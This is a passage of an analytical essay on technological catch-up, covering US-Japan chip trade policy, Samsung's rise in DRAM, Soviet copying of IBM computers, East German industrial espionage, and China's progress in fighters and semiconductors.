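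The industry had already asked Washington for help. In 1983 its trade association accused Japan of unfair practices, according to the Cato Institute, and the VLSI project became one of the American grievances. On 31 July 1986 the two governments signed a five-year agreement. Japan promised to stop dumping chips (selling them abroad below cost or below the home price) in all markets, not just the American one. It also agreed to help foreign firms win 20 per cent of its chip market within five years.

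On 27 March 1987 President Reagan announced tariffs of 100 per cent on 300 million dollars' worth of Japanese imports. His administration said Japan had broken the agreement. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, calls this the first and largest action of its kind against Japan since the Second World War. According to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Japan Trade War*, the administration complained that Japanese firms were still dumping chips in third countries and that American firms could not get more than 10 per cent of the Japanese market.

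The dumping stopped, and foreign firms gained a little ground in Japan. But Bartl argues in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that higher chip prices crippled American electronics makers. Baldwin (1994) concludes in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the agreement harmed American industrial interests more than Japanese ones. The agreement in effect set a minimum price, which gave memory makers, about 90 per cent of them Japanese, unusually high profits. The minimum did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their foreign rivals. Newcomers such as Samsung of South Korea could also sell at the higher prices. According to a 1994 version of Irwin's study, American computer makers eventually forced their government to drop the anti-dumping terms, which were partly illegal under international trade rules.

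American producers saw the higher prices as proof that Japan had sold cheaply to drive them out and was now profiting. Flamm (1993) describes another possibility. Under American pressure in the early 1980s, the Japanese government had pushed its chipmakers to export less, in effect approving an export cartel, so the trade policy could itself have caused the behaviour that seemed to justify it. Either way, the agreement came a year after most American firms had left DRAM, and it did not bring them back.

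Leaving the memory market turned out better for American firms than most commentators expected. Intel and others concentrated on chips in which design mattered more than manufacturing cost, and demand for those chips grew with the personal computer. By 1992 the United States had regained a slight lead over Japan in the overall semiconductor market, though Japanese firms still dominated memory.

### From over 70 per cent to about 10

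Japanese firms held more than 70 per cent of the world DRAM market until around 1990. Their share had fallen to about 10 per cent by 2008, when Chuma and Hashimoto were writing.

The Japanese firms lost on cost, though they kept up in research and presented leading designs at the main technical conferences through the 1990s. In 1996 Micron was selling a 16M chip with 28 per cent of the area of NEC's 1991 version, while NEC had reduced its own to 71 per cent. Micron could therefore fit about two and a half times as many chips on a wafer of the same size. An early-1990s survey by the University of California, Berkeley found that Japanese factories still had better yields than American ones but generally took longer to process each layer of a chip.

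Okuyama blames habits from the years of success. Japanese firms had mainly sold to makers of large computers, who wanted very reliable chips, and were slow to switch to cheaper chips when demand moved to personal computers. Equipment makers had also built much of the manufacturing know-how into machines that any firm with enough money could buy, so the skill of Japanese factories did less to keep newcomers out.

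The Japanese firms' financial advantage disappeared too. A new factory came to cost hundreds of billions of yen, and the companies judged their divisions by results in each accounting period. Managers could lose their jobs after two losing periods in a row, so they would not build during a slump. They waited until profits returned, so their new capacity was ready just as prices were falling again. American chipmakers had made a similar mistake in the 1970s.

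DRAM prices collapsed in 1996, and the Japanese firms began to withdraw. Fujitsu left in 1998. NEC and Hitachi moved their DRAM business into a joint company, Elpida, in 1999, and Toshiba and Mitsubishi Electric left in 2001 and 2002. Elpida, the last Japanese producer, entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2012. Micron, the Idaho firm that had stayed in DRAM when most of the American industry gave up, bought it.

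## How did South Korea then overtake Japan?

In 1983, when Japanese firms dominated the world market for memory chips, South Korea's semiconductor industry mostly packaged chips for foreign companies. Processing silicon wafers, the work that makes the circuits, accounted for only 4.3 per cent of its production, according to Kim (1996), in *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry*. By 1993 the Korean company Samsung was selling more memory chips than anyone else. Okuyama puts its share of the DRAM market that year at 13.5 per cent, just ahead of Toshiba's 12.8 per cent. South Korea as a whole passed Japan in 1999, by Shin's figures.

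### The decision of 1983

Samsung had some experience making simple chips. In 1974 Lee Kun-hee, a son of the founder, used his own money to buy half of a small Korean chipmaker after his father turned the idea down. The factory was poorly equipped and kept losing money. Samsung offered the American firm Fairchild 30 per cent of the business in exchange for 64K technology, but Samsung's technical level was too low. The business finally made a profit by concentrating on chips for watches.

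Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, announced on 15 March 1983 that the company would make advanced memory chips. According to Kim, he chose DRAM because the market was large and Japanese firms had shown that a newcomer could break into it. A memory chip is also simpler to design than a microprocessor, so a firm weak in design could compete by becoming good at production. Samsung wanted a secure supply too, because the chips it imported from Japan for its televisions and other products often arrived late.

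The government's economists expected Lee to fail. The Korea Development Institute, a public research body, argued in a confidential report that to succeed in chipmaking, a country needed more than 100 million people, an income per head above 10,000 dollars and a home market that bought more than half of its chips. In East Asia, only Japan met these conditions. A senior official said privately that the venture would be Lee's first business failure.

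### Buying designs and hiring people

Samsung licensed the designs for its 64K and 256K chips from Micron, a young Idaho firm, and production technology from Sharp of Japan, drawing on the United States and Japan for what each did best. Accounts differ on what Sharp supplied. Okuyama lists its CMOS process and the method for making a 16K DRAM, while Kim, who used a Samsung company history, lists a different type of 16K memory and a 256K read-only chip. Either way, much of Samsung's process knowledge came from Japan.

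Korean firms could easily find companies willing to sell them chip technology. Kenney (1998), in *Institutions and Knowledge*, points out that American firms were leaving the DRAM business under Japanese pressure and had less reason to protect their designs. He cites a count of 53 technology agreements signed by Korean chip firms, 48 of which concerned wafer processing.

A licence did not guarantee a working product. The rival Korean group Hyundai entered the industry in 1983 with no experience in electronics, and began with static memory, a more complicated chip than DRAM, to avoid competing with the Japanese. Design faults kept its yields low until the end of 1985. Hyundai then bought DRAM designs from Vitelic, a small American company, but fewer than 30 per cent of its 256K chips worked. It learned the process properly by making 256K chips under contract for Texas Instruments from 1986,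 and first made a profit in 1988.

Samsung was more successful at acquiring skill along with the designs. It set up a subsidiary in Santa Clara, California, and recruited Korean scientists with doctorates who had worked at Stanford University and at chip companies such as Intel. The subsidiary developed chips, trained engineers from Korea and passed its results to the parent company for mass production. Samsung also hired specialists from Toshiba, Hitachi and other Japanese firms at high salaries. In 1986 Toshiba managers toured a Samsung factory under construction and in return showed Samsung their newest plant, at Oita. According to Okuyama, Samsung then hired the plant's production manager and built a factory with equivalent equipment.

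The management scholar Linsu Kim (not the Kim of the 1996 paper) saw this accumulation of knowledge as the central reason for Korea's industrial success. Kenney, who draws on his work, calls the Silicon Valley outposts the most important source of knowledge for the Korean DRAM industry. The outposts gave Korean firms access to people who had already solved the problems and had tacit knowledge that a licence could not convey.

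Korean firms often used other companies' patents first and paid for them after losing in court or settling. Kenney cites an estimate that royalties to American companies came to more than 10 per cent of the value of Korean chip production, and royalties to Japanese companies to another 2 per cent. Samsung paid Texas Instruments alone an estimated 300 to 350 million dollars in 1995.

### A factory in six months

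Samsung built its first DRAM factory, at Giheung, in under seven months, from 12 September 1983 to the end of March 1984. Okuyama says that such a plant normally took 18 months in the United States or Japan. Moon, in *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle*, gives the usual time as two to three years. Crews worked around the clock, with no break for the New Year, and Lee checked progress every day.

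The share of chips that worked also rose quickly, from 51 per cent in the factory's fourth month to 75 per cent by September, a yield Okuyama considers comparable with that of Japanese factories.

Okuyama warns against reading too much into these times. He writes that the Americans and Japanese had already done the hard work of developing the technology, and Samsung followed the path they had opened. Samsung could buy machines with much of the production know-how built in. He still finds it astonishing that a company could start two generations of chips in two years in a country that had never made them.

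### The lag by generation

The table compares Samsung with the first company to sell each generation of chip. The first sellers' dates up to the 4M chip come from Chuma and Hashimoto's list, and the rest come from Okuyama, Kim, Shin and Kenney. For the 256K chip, 1985 is the year Samsung finished the factory for it.

| Chip | First on the market | Samsung developed it | Samsung produced it | Samsung's lag |
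|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | Hitachi, 1980 | November 1983 | 1984 | 4 years |
| 256K | Fujitsu, 1983 | October 1984 | 1985 | 2 years |
| 1M | Toshiba, 1986 | 1985 or 1986 | 1987 | 1 year |
| 4M | Hitachi, 1989 | February 1988 | Late 1989 | Less than a year |
| 16M | Samsung, 1991 | About 1990 | 1991 | None |
| 64M | – | 1992 | – | None in development |
| 256M | – | Mid-1990s | – | Ahead in development |

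Okuyama and Moon both credit Samsung with the world's first 64M chip, and Kenney reports that it demonstrated the first fully working 256M chip. The first company to develop a chip was not always the first to sell it. Toshiba had a 16M sample in 1989, slightly before Samsung, and Toshiba's ran much faster, but Samsung was the first to mass-produce 16M chips.

The lag for the 256K chip is the most disputed. It was about one year from Fujitsu's first sales to Samsung's working chip, and two to Samsung's factory. Okuyama says that American and Japanese firms had finished developing the chip several years before Samsung, which would make the lag longer. According to Kim, the Korean government was worried about a trade dispute with Washington and persuaded Samsung to wait a year before announcing its 1984 success, so anyone relying on the announcement would date it too late.

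Kenney also gives longer lags for later chips, two years at 1M and one year at 4M. He says that a government project developed the 1M chip in 1988 and the 4M chip in 1990. But Kim, who interviewed officials and companies, dates the 4M chip to 1988 and the 16M chip to 1990, and says that Samsung developed the 1M chip by itself. Kenney's dates for the project seem to belong to the next generation of chips.

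### How Samsung gained time

Samsung saved time by doing in parallel what other firms did in sequence. When a production line had a problem, engineers elsewhere usually checked the most likely cause, then the next most likely. Samsung narrowed the causes to about five areas and investigated them all at once, according to Shin, who interviewed company officials in 2004. Designers, process engineers and production staff formed a single task force under close supervision from senior managers. This was easy because Samsung was the only major chipmaker with its design and production facilities on one site. Many production problems came to light while the chip was still in development.

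Samsung also worked on more than one generation at once, as the Japanese had done with the 16K and 64K chips. It developed the 4M and 16M chips almost simultaneously, and later worked on the 16M, 64M and 256M together. This brought the next chip forward and made the current one cheaper, because Samsung could use the finer lines of a future chip to shrink the one it was already selling. In principle, cutting the line width from 0.42 to 0.35 micrometres reduces a chip's area to (0.35 ÷ 0.42)², or 69 per cent, of what it was. Samsung's 16M chip shrank from 126.7 square millimetres in 1991 to 93 in 1993 and 60 at the end of 1995, when a wafer could hold about twice as many as in 1991.

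By the late 1980s, the capacitors that store each bit no longer fitted on the flat surface of the chip, and DRAM makers faced a risky choice between digging trenches for them in the silicon and stacking them above it. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest DRAM makers, chose trenches, while Samsung and Hitachi chose stacks. Moon credits Samsung's decision to Lee Kun-hee, who had become chairman in 1987 and thought that building upwards would be easier. Shin reports a more technical reason, that trench cells were consistent in quality but hard to shrink.

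The stacked cell turned out better. Toshiba and NEC had trouble with yields, switched to stacking partway through development and were late with the 4M chip. But cell design alone cannot explain Samsung's rise, since Hitachi also chose stacking and led the market only briefly before Samsung passed it.

Samsung also moved early from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers, which only IBM had done before. Shin's figures, which come from Samsung, show why the company thought it worth the risk. An 8-inch line cost 1.4 times as much per wafer but produced 1.8 times as many chips, so equipment cost per chip fell to 78 per cent of the 6-inch level. The industry was in recession, and suppliers gave heavy discounts to a customer willing to try new machines. Samsung therefore paid only 1.2 times as much per wafer, which cut the equipment cost per chip to 67 per cent. It also moved early to 12-inch wafers, starting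 pilot production in 1997, two to four years ahead of its competitors.

These discounts were one benefit of investing when others would not. Samsung increased its spending in 1998 while competitors were cutting theirs, and its investment peaked in 2003, when the rest of the industry was investing least. Its new factories were therefore ready for the next shortage, while the Japanese firms' factories came too late. From 1987 to 1992 Samsung's semiconductor division spent 39.8 per cent of its revenue on plant and equipment, compared with an industry average of 20.5 per cent. Shin estimates that Samsung invested 396 million dollars a year in DRAM between 1988 and 1991, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the largest Japanese investor.

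Most of this spending came before Samsung took the lead, which suggests that it helped cause Samsung's success and did not just result from a growing firm having more to spend. Samsung had also kept investing in the mid-1980s, when it was losing money on every chip generation it sold.

### Who paid for the losses

Samsung entered the market as prices were collapsing. A 64K chip sold for about 3 dollars in mid-1984, and Samsung began exporting its own that autumn. By mid-1985 the price was 30 cents. American demand for personal computers had weakened, and Japanese firms were cutting prices aggressively. By the end of 1986 Samsung had lost about 200 billion won (some 250 million dollars) on chips, according to a study that Kim cites. Its investment in 1984 and 1985 was three times its semiconductor sales.

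Samsung was a chaebol, one of the family-controlled conglomerates that dominate the Korean economy, and other parts of the group covered the losses. The money came from its profitable telecommunications business and from Samsung Electronics, which made televisions and household appliances. Hyundai's founder likewise accepted losses for up to five years and paid for them from his other companies. Hyundai lost $345 million on its first attempt, a factory in Silicon Valley.

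Japanese chipmakers had used the same kind of support against American firms in the 1970s. Shin argues that the Korean groups could go further because a single family controlled each of them. Professional managers ran the Japanese companies, whose alliances had no central office that could order every member to support one business.

The 1986 agreement between Washington and Tokyo brought relief by in effect setting a minimum price. Prices of the 256K chip stopped falling and rose slightly over the next three years, and Japanese firms cut production. Demand from American computer makers grew, and by the end of 1987 there was a severe shortage. With few American suppliers left, buyers turned to Korea. Lee Kun-hee chose to keep making large numbers of 256K chips while the Japanese and American firms moved on to the next generation. Okuyama writes that this decision led to a net profit of 320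 billion won in 1988 alone, which is more than the whole deficit at the end of 1986.

The agreement was luck for Samsung, which had no part in it. It may have saved the business, since a study that Kim cites describes the firm's finances by then as very risky. But Samsung could profit from the shortage only because it had built its second factory, for 256K chips, while prices were collapsing.

### Windows of opportunity

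Shin uses the Korean case to explain why industry leadership changes hands at some times and not at others. He takes the idea of a window of opportunity from Carlota Perez and Luc Soete, and its later form from Keun Lee and Franco Malerba, who distinguish windows opened by new technology, by new demand, and by changes in public policy or institutions. Whether a follower takes the lead when a window opens depends on how it responds and on whether the leader responds badly.

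The 1986 agreement gave Samsung an opportunity. The change of wafer size and the new cell designs gave it another, because the leaders could choose the wrong technology. The Japanese firms had also begun to see DRAM as a low-profit commodity and were putting money into custom chips. Korean firms had already spent heavily on DRAM and lacked the design skills for anything else, so they had to lower their costs or fail.

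Shin argues that nobody repeated what Samsung had done because the windows of opportunity narrowed after 1993. A DRAM chip had to meet about ten technical standards in the early 1990s, but the later DDR2 type had to meet about 330. The leading firm helped write these standards, so it knew sooner what to build. Samsung also made flash memory on ageing DRAM lines, which spread the cost of its factories over more products, and a newcomer with only one product could not do that.

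A window of opportunity is easy to identify after a follower has used it, so testing the theory requires a case in which the same window was open to several followers. The 1986 agreement is such a case. Higher prices helped Taiwanese newcomers as well as Korean ones, yet no Taiwanese firm took the lead. Shin thinks that when Samsung made its technological choices, the latecomers' own situation and institutions mattered more than any new opening. He also thinks that skill in mass production was common to the Japanese and Korean successes. The best reading of his evidence is that higher prices let Samsung survive, while its speed in production and willingness to invest put it ahead.

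### The state and the conglomerate

The Korean state helped Samsung's chip business more before 1983 than afterwards, though mostly by accident. The government controlled the banks, and in the 1970s it used cheap loans to push large companies into steel, shipbuilding, chemicals and other heavy industries, requiring them to export in return. Kim notes that these loans made up about 60 per cent of the big banks' lending, and that by the early 1980s the ten largest chaebol accounted for about a fifth of industrial production. These conglomerates could therefore afford to enter an expensive industry and lose money in it for years.

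The government gave the chip industry itself little help. *The Korean Semiconductor Industry* (Mushkudiani, 2000) records that the government planned a promotion fund for electronics in 1969 but did not create it until 1979. It launched no significant research projects or chip factories in the 1970s, although it had planned some. By 1983 a new government was fighting inflation and wanted to intervene less.

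The government's first large contribution came in 1986, when the Ministry of Science and Technology joined Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) in a project to develop the 4M chip. Public bodies paid about 50 million dollars and the companies about 47 million. If the public money was divided equally, Samsung received about 17 million dollars over nearly three years, or roughly 4 per cent of what it soon invested in DRAM in a single year. The companies did the work in their own laboratories because they did not trust each other. Samsung was already developing the chip when it joined.

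The project helped Samsung's Korean rivals more than it helped Samsung. Hyundai and Goldstar had representatives on the committee that assessed each company's progress, so they learned what Samsung had achieved. Later projects were of little use even to them. Officials and companies told Kim that the firms kept taking part mainly because they feared the government would leave them out of something better.

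The chaebol therefore deserve most of the credit for the catch-up after 1983, and the state deserves credit for building them up. That policy also left Korea with few capable small firms to supply equipment and materials. In 1989 Korean chipmakers still imported 97 per cent of their equipment. When DRAM prices collapsed in 1996 and the Korean currency did the same in late 1997, the chipmakers had to pay for new machines in dollars and yen while earning much less for their chips. Kenney, writing during the crisis, asked whether the strategy had been worthwhile.

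Samsung fared better than Hyundai and LG, which had to merge their chip businesses. The merged company, Hynix, struggled until the early 2000s. Its recovery owed much to a senior Samsung engineer who moved there in 2001 and introduced Samsung's production methods. Even so, Moon reports that 42 companies declined to buy Hynix before the SK group took it over in 2012. In the second quarter of 2022 it was the world's second-largest DRAM maker, with 27.4 per cent of the market, behind Samsung with 43.5 per cent.

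## Why did some followers stay behind?

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and Samsung caught up with the Japanese chipmakers within eight years of entering their market. But Soviet engineers spent about two decades copying IBM's computers and never caught up. East German factories stayed far behind West German ones despite a steady supply of stolen secrets, and China still trails in jet engines and advanced chips. The followers that stayed behind had determined governments and plenty of information about the leader's technology, so neither was enough.

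### Choosing IBM's design

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. A customer who outgrew one machine could move to a bigger one and keep the software. Most Soviet computers could not run each other's programs, and their makers left users to write much of their own software. The Soviet Union had about 8,500 digital computers in use, against more than 100,000 in the United States, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973).

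Soviet leaders knew they were falling behind in computing before they decided to copy a foreign computer. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to show that in 1967 they acknowledged that their earlier measures had failed and the gap was still growing. That January a commission chose IBM's System/360 as the model for a new series called Ryad ("row"), and in December the government ordered up to 28 new plants. Some officials still preferred similar British or German machines, and the choice of IBM became final only at the end of 1969. By then five East European countries had reluctantly joined the project, although they had computer plans of their own.

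V. K. Levin, who ran the pilot project, defends the choice of IBM's design in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. The British and German systems were less well documented, and the foreign currency for their licences did not arrive in time. He also thought that nobody in the Soviet Union would seriously try to write basic software comparable in scope to IBM's. A machine that could run IBM's programs could use a library that had taken IBM and its customers years to build.

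### What the engineers copied

According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), the Ryad engineers adopted IBM's architecture, meaning the instructions a computer understands and the format of its data, so that a program written for one machine would in principle run on the other. They also used IBM's operating systems, including the English commands, which some Soviet operators had to look up in a dictionary. Unlike Tupolev's team with the B-29, they did not copy any machine part by part, and their circuits were of a different type from IBM's.

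The difference between IBM's components and Soviet ones caused much of the trouble. In most of these machines, a layer of code called microcode turns each instruction into steps for the circuits. IBM's microcode was written for its own components and was practically useless on Soviet ones, so the engineers had to write new code. An East German model ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020.

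Western experts judged that duplicating IBM's operating systems took the Soviet bloc about as long as IBM had taken to write them. CIA analysts attributed this to differences in hardware and to the tedium of the work, which put off young programmers. They also thought that assembling and testing large software systems was hard to learn from reading.

Published sources could also mislead. For the ES-1050, a large computer, Soviet designers used circuit boards with 12 layers, while American designers typically used no more than four. Western journals had praised such boards, and the Soviet designers may not have known that American firms had since become less keen on them because too many came out faulty. After installation, some ES-1050s barely worked for long periods.

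### Seven years late, then eight

The table gives the CIA's dates for the two Ryad generations, with the lag calculated from the start of production.

| IBM family | IBM production began | Copy | First prototypes | Production began | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 | 1964–65 | Ryad I | 1971 | 1972 | About 7 years |
| System/370 | 1970–71 | Ryad II | 1976 | About 1979 | About 8 years |

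The Soviet copies of IBM computers were further behind than their release dates suggest. The most important feature of IBM's System/370 was virtual memory, which lets a program use disc storage almost as if it were main memory, and the Soviet Ryad II machines shipped in late 1979 did not have it. Analysts expected the Soviet bloc to be using computers in the late 1980s that were comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. Each Ryad generation had to recover its cost over about seven years, while IBM kept improving its computers.

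Shortages of parts were as serious a problem as design. Planners seem to have hoped to build 3,000 to 5,000 Ryad computers a year by 1975, but in 1973 the CIA expected a few hundred. Building 3,000 of the simplest models a year would have taken 50 to 60 million integrated circuits. Soviet factories had made 30 to 40 million in 1972, and arms producers wanted them too. The machines would also have needed 10,000 disc units, which the country hardly produced. The Soviet bloc eventually built more than 15,000 Ryad machines over some three decades, fewer than American industry made in 1972 alone.

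Customers put little pressure on computer makers. Levin recalls in the museum's essay that hardly any organisation in the mid-1960s could name a concrete problem that urgently needed a computer. An ES-1030 cost about 900,000 roubles, almost three times the price of the older Minsk-32, so CIA analysts expected smaller users to resist it. The Minsk factory, which was supposed to switch to Ryads, planned to triple its output of the obsolete Minsk-32 instead.

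### What happened to Soviet designs

The main Soviet alternative to copying IBM was the Ural family, which Bashir Rameev designed in Penza. *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) reports that Rameev's plan for a range of compatible Urals appeared a year and a half before a similar publication about IBM's System/360. In October 1967 Rameev and Viktor Glushkov, a leading computer scientist in Kiev, warned the responsible ministry that copying IBM meant building the computers of the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s. The ministry copied IBM anyway, and the Ural line ended even though its engineers had already designed a version with integrated circuits.

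Malinovsky believes the Ural computers would have grown into an advanced series, though he concedes that they had little software. Levin thinks the copying succeeded. Neither is a neutral witness, since Malinovsky came from Glushkov's institute and Levin ran the rival project. The shortage of integrated circuits and disc drives would have held back an original Soviet design as well.

One Soviet design, Sergei Lebedev's fast scientific computer BESM-6, stayed in production after the decision, for 19 years in all from 1968. In Part II of his essay, Levin recalls that Ryad's supporters had to work out a "new philosophy" in the early 1970s to explain Ryad's advantages over the BESM-6. He also admits that Ryad systems serving many users at terminals became reasonably advanced only in 1985 to 1987, when personal computers were about to make them obsolete.

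Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister who had launched the Soviet project to copy IBM's computers, later said that of the two paths "we chose the wrong one". *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) quotes him and argues that the choice made the Soviet Union dependent on the West for new ideas in computing. The archives show that the gap was already growing, so copying did not cause the lag. But it made the lag permanent, because Soviet engineers could not start on a new generation of computers until IBM had released it.

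### Copied chips and an American engineer

The integrated circuits inside the smaller Ryads were also copies. The Soviet 155 series matched Texas Instruments' 7400 series pin for pin, and its first circuit diagrams were identical. Production problems then forced a change. One transistor in these chips tends to switch off slowly. American makers fixed this by adding gold, but Soviet designers added an extra transistor, probably because they could not place the gold precisely enough. The CIA judged the Soviet manufacturing technology to be five to seven years behind the American.

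Soviet chips also had pins 2.5 millimetres apart, while Western chips had them a tenth of an inch (2.54 millimetres) apart. On a chip with 20 pins along each side, the difference adds up to 0.76 millimetres, enough to stop it fitting a Western socket. The chips therefore could not be sold outside the Soviet bloc, and their makers never had to compete for foreign buyers as Samsung did.

The Soviet Union even had an experienced American engineer, Alfred Sarant, a member of Julius Rosenberg's spy ring who had worked on communications and radar at Bell Laboratories. He fled the United States in 1950 and reached the Soviet Union in the mid-1950s under the name Philip Staros. In 1962 he persuaded Nikita Khrushchev to build a microelectronics centre at Zelenograd, near Moscow. Malinovsky reports that Staros took American journals home every day and that colleagues read up on the American literature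 before asking to see him. Officials disliked having a foreigner in charge of military work and resented that he hired on ability, without regard to party membership. He lost his post at the centre the year after Khrushchev fell.

The Soviet Union found chipmaking equipment harder to get than ideas. COCOM, the Western allies' export-control committee, restricted its sale. Much American, British, French and Japanese equipment still reached Soviet plants, but by 1973 the Soviet Union had been unable to buy a complete factory for integrated circuits.

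### What East German spying bought

East Germany offers a rare chance to measure the benefit of stolen technology, because records survive of the reports its foreign intelligence service received from informants. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) covers the period from 1970 to 1989. It links the reports to branches of industry and tests whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in the branches that received more information. It measures total factor productivity, which is the output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital used.

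By one paper's estimate, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. An earlier version of the paper put the effect at 9.5 per cent, so the size depends on the method. A few high-quality reports produced most of the gain, which was larger in branches that were already close to the West German level. Holloway made a similar point about the Soviet physicists who used Fuchs's reports.

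The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, summarised the 2017 version in *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020). The summary reports a 41 per cent gain in electronics and a return of more than 500 to 1 on a programme that cost 11 million euros. But it also puts West German productivity at 3.6 times the East German level. If the published estimate applies to that ratio, two decades of spying raised East German productivity from about 24 per cent of the Western level to about 28 per cent.

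The estimate could still be too high. The study allows for other kinds of technology transfer, but the government may have sent both its spies and its best engineers to the branches it cared about most. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the benefit may have gone to branches other than the one a report was filed under.

Spying also seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research and development, plausibly because it gave cheap access to other people's results. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) describes espionage as a substitute for research that is cheaper but riskier and yields fewer breakthroughs. A country that relies on it may narrow the gap for a time but lose the people who could have closed it.

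### Are weapons getting harder to imitate?

Scholars of international relations have generally assumed, as Gerschenkron did for industry, that latecomers save time by using what the leader has worked out. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons have become so complex that imitating them no longer saves time or money, even though globalisation and better communications help followers.

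The more complex a weapon is, the more parts must work together, and a small fault in one can ruin the whole. As Andrea and Mauro Gilli explain in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in a fighter with a single engine, such as the American F-35. Stolen drawings do not show a factory how to build engines that reliable.

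The Gillis compare Germany's effort to match HMS Dreadnought with China's effort to match the American F-22. Britain commissioned the Dreadnought in 1906. Its main guns were all large, and it made older battleships obsolete. Germany commissioned its first comparable ship less than three years later. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22, and the Gillis considered it still inferior.

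The comparison is suggestive, but complexity is only one difference between the cases. Imperial Germany was already a leading maker of steel and machinery, whereas China started its stealth programme with a weak aircraft industry. The Diplomat's commentary *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) adds that export controls and patents also keep technology from spreading, and that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, through which a follower can buy what it cannot copy. China bought Russian fighters and engines. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2019) warned that China might match American military technology even though the Soviet Union never had.

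### Chinese engines and fighters since 2019

In 2019 Andrea and Mauro Gilli listed jet engines, stealth and aerospace software among China's main weaknesses. Engines had caused trouble even in the J-15, an older-generation carrier fighter. The hottest parts of a jet engine operate in gas above the melting point of their metal, so they need special alloys, internal cooling and very consistent manufacturing.

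China has made clear progress since then. Early J-20s used Russian engines, but in 2021 China displayed the aircraft with a Chinese engine, the WS-10. A more powerful engine, the WS-15, has been flying on J-20s since about 2023. In September 2025 China showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off from an aircraft carrier. By most estimates China now has more J-20s than the United States has F-22s, which went out of production in 2011.

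The older J-10C has also seen combat. American officials told Reuters in May 2025 that a Pakistani J-10C had shot down at least two Indian aircraft. The reported shootdowns are evidence for the missile and sensors as much as for the aircraft, and they are little evidence about stealth.

The Gillis were therefore right that imitation would be slow. China needed about 16 years from the F-22's entry into service to show a stealth fighter with a Chinese engine. Their claim that the difficulty keeps a follower out has less support, since China now builds such aircraft in quantity. They expected China to lag in how long its engines last between overhauls and how well its aircraft avoid radar, but nobody outside China can check either for the J-20.

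Civil engines are further behind. The C919, China's new airliner, entered service in 2023 with engines from an American-French company. The US government suspended exports of these engines for several weeks during a trade dispute in 2025, and the Chinese replacement was still in testing at the end of that year.

### China's position in chips

Outsiders can judge Chinese chips more easily than Chinese fighters, because laboratories can buy products that contain the chips and take them apart. The Canadian firm TechInsights has done this with phones, memory modules and storage drives. The table separates what Chinese firms had shown by the end of 2025 from what they or others had only announced or reported.

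| Field | Shown by the end of 2025 | When leading firms reached that step | Announced or reported only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic chips, which calculate | SMIC: 7-nanometre class in 2023, a denser successor in 2025 | 2018 and 2020 | Larger output of AI chips |
| DRAM | CXMT: DDR5, the newest standard type | 2020 | HBM3, stacked memory for AI chips, in 2026 |
| Flash memory | YMTC: 232 layers in 2022 | 2022 | – |
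| Lithography | Machines for 90-nanometre chips | Early 2000s | A more advanced machine on trial at SMIC, and a prototype using extreme ultraviolet light |

In logic chips, China stayed about five years behind the leader. SMIC's 7-nanometre chip, found in a Huawei phone, came five years after the first from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC's 2025 successor came five years after TSMC's 5-nanometre process and is less dense. By then TSMC was starting volume production at 2 nanometres. Each smaller nanometre figure stands for a denser generation of chips, though it no longer describes any actual dimension.

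China has done better in memory, as Japan and South Korea did before it. *How Did Samsung Become the DRAM Champion?* (Lim, 2020) still put South Korea more than five years ahead in DRAM. China's CXMT built partly on the technology of Qimonda, a bankrupt German chipmaker, and South Korean prosecutors have accused former Samsung employees of passing DRAM secrets to it. By the end of 2024 CXMT was selling DDR5, four years after South Korea's SK Hynix launched it. In flash memory, China's YMTC had reached the frontier by 2022, shortly before the United States restricted its access to American equipment.

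Lithography machines print the circuit patterns on wafers, and they are China's greatest weakness in chipmaking. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength can draw finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government has not let it export them to China. SMIC makes its best chips on older ASML machines by exposing some layers several times, and each extra step costs money and can spoil chips. SMIC does not publish its yields, so a working chip in a phone does not prove that SMIC can make many of them cheaply.

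Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built an EUV prototype. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for one by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips in 2019. The Chinese team knows that the method works, but it has to find or replace suppliers of mirrors and lasers that took those same years to develop.

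### What the successful followers had

Advances at the frontier hurt a follower most when it plans to copy the current product, as the Soviet Union had already found with the Tu-4. Samsung avoided this problem by developing several generations of chip at once. The Ryad engineers could not do this, because they needed IBM's specifications to build a machine compatible with its next series, and IBM had not yet published them.

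Access to suppliers explains much of the difference between Samsung and the Soviet computer makers. Samsung bought its chipmaking machines from willing sellers in Japan and the United States. The Soviet Union had to build its own suppliers or evade an embargo. It had built its own suppliers for the atomic bomb, but the government needed only a few bombs and would pay any price for them. Computers required millions of cheap, reliable parts every year, which the government could not get by ordering factories to make them.

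Demanding customers gave Japanese and Korean chipmakers a reason to improve and told them where they were failing. Soviet factories had captive buyers who often saw little use for the product. Chinese chipmakers are in a better position than Soviet factories were, since their customer Huawei has to compete with foreign phones.

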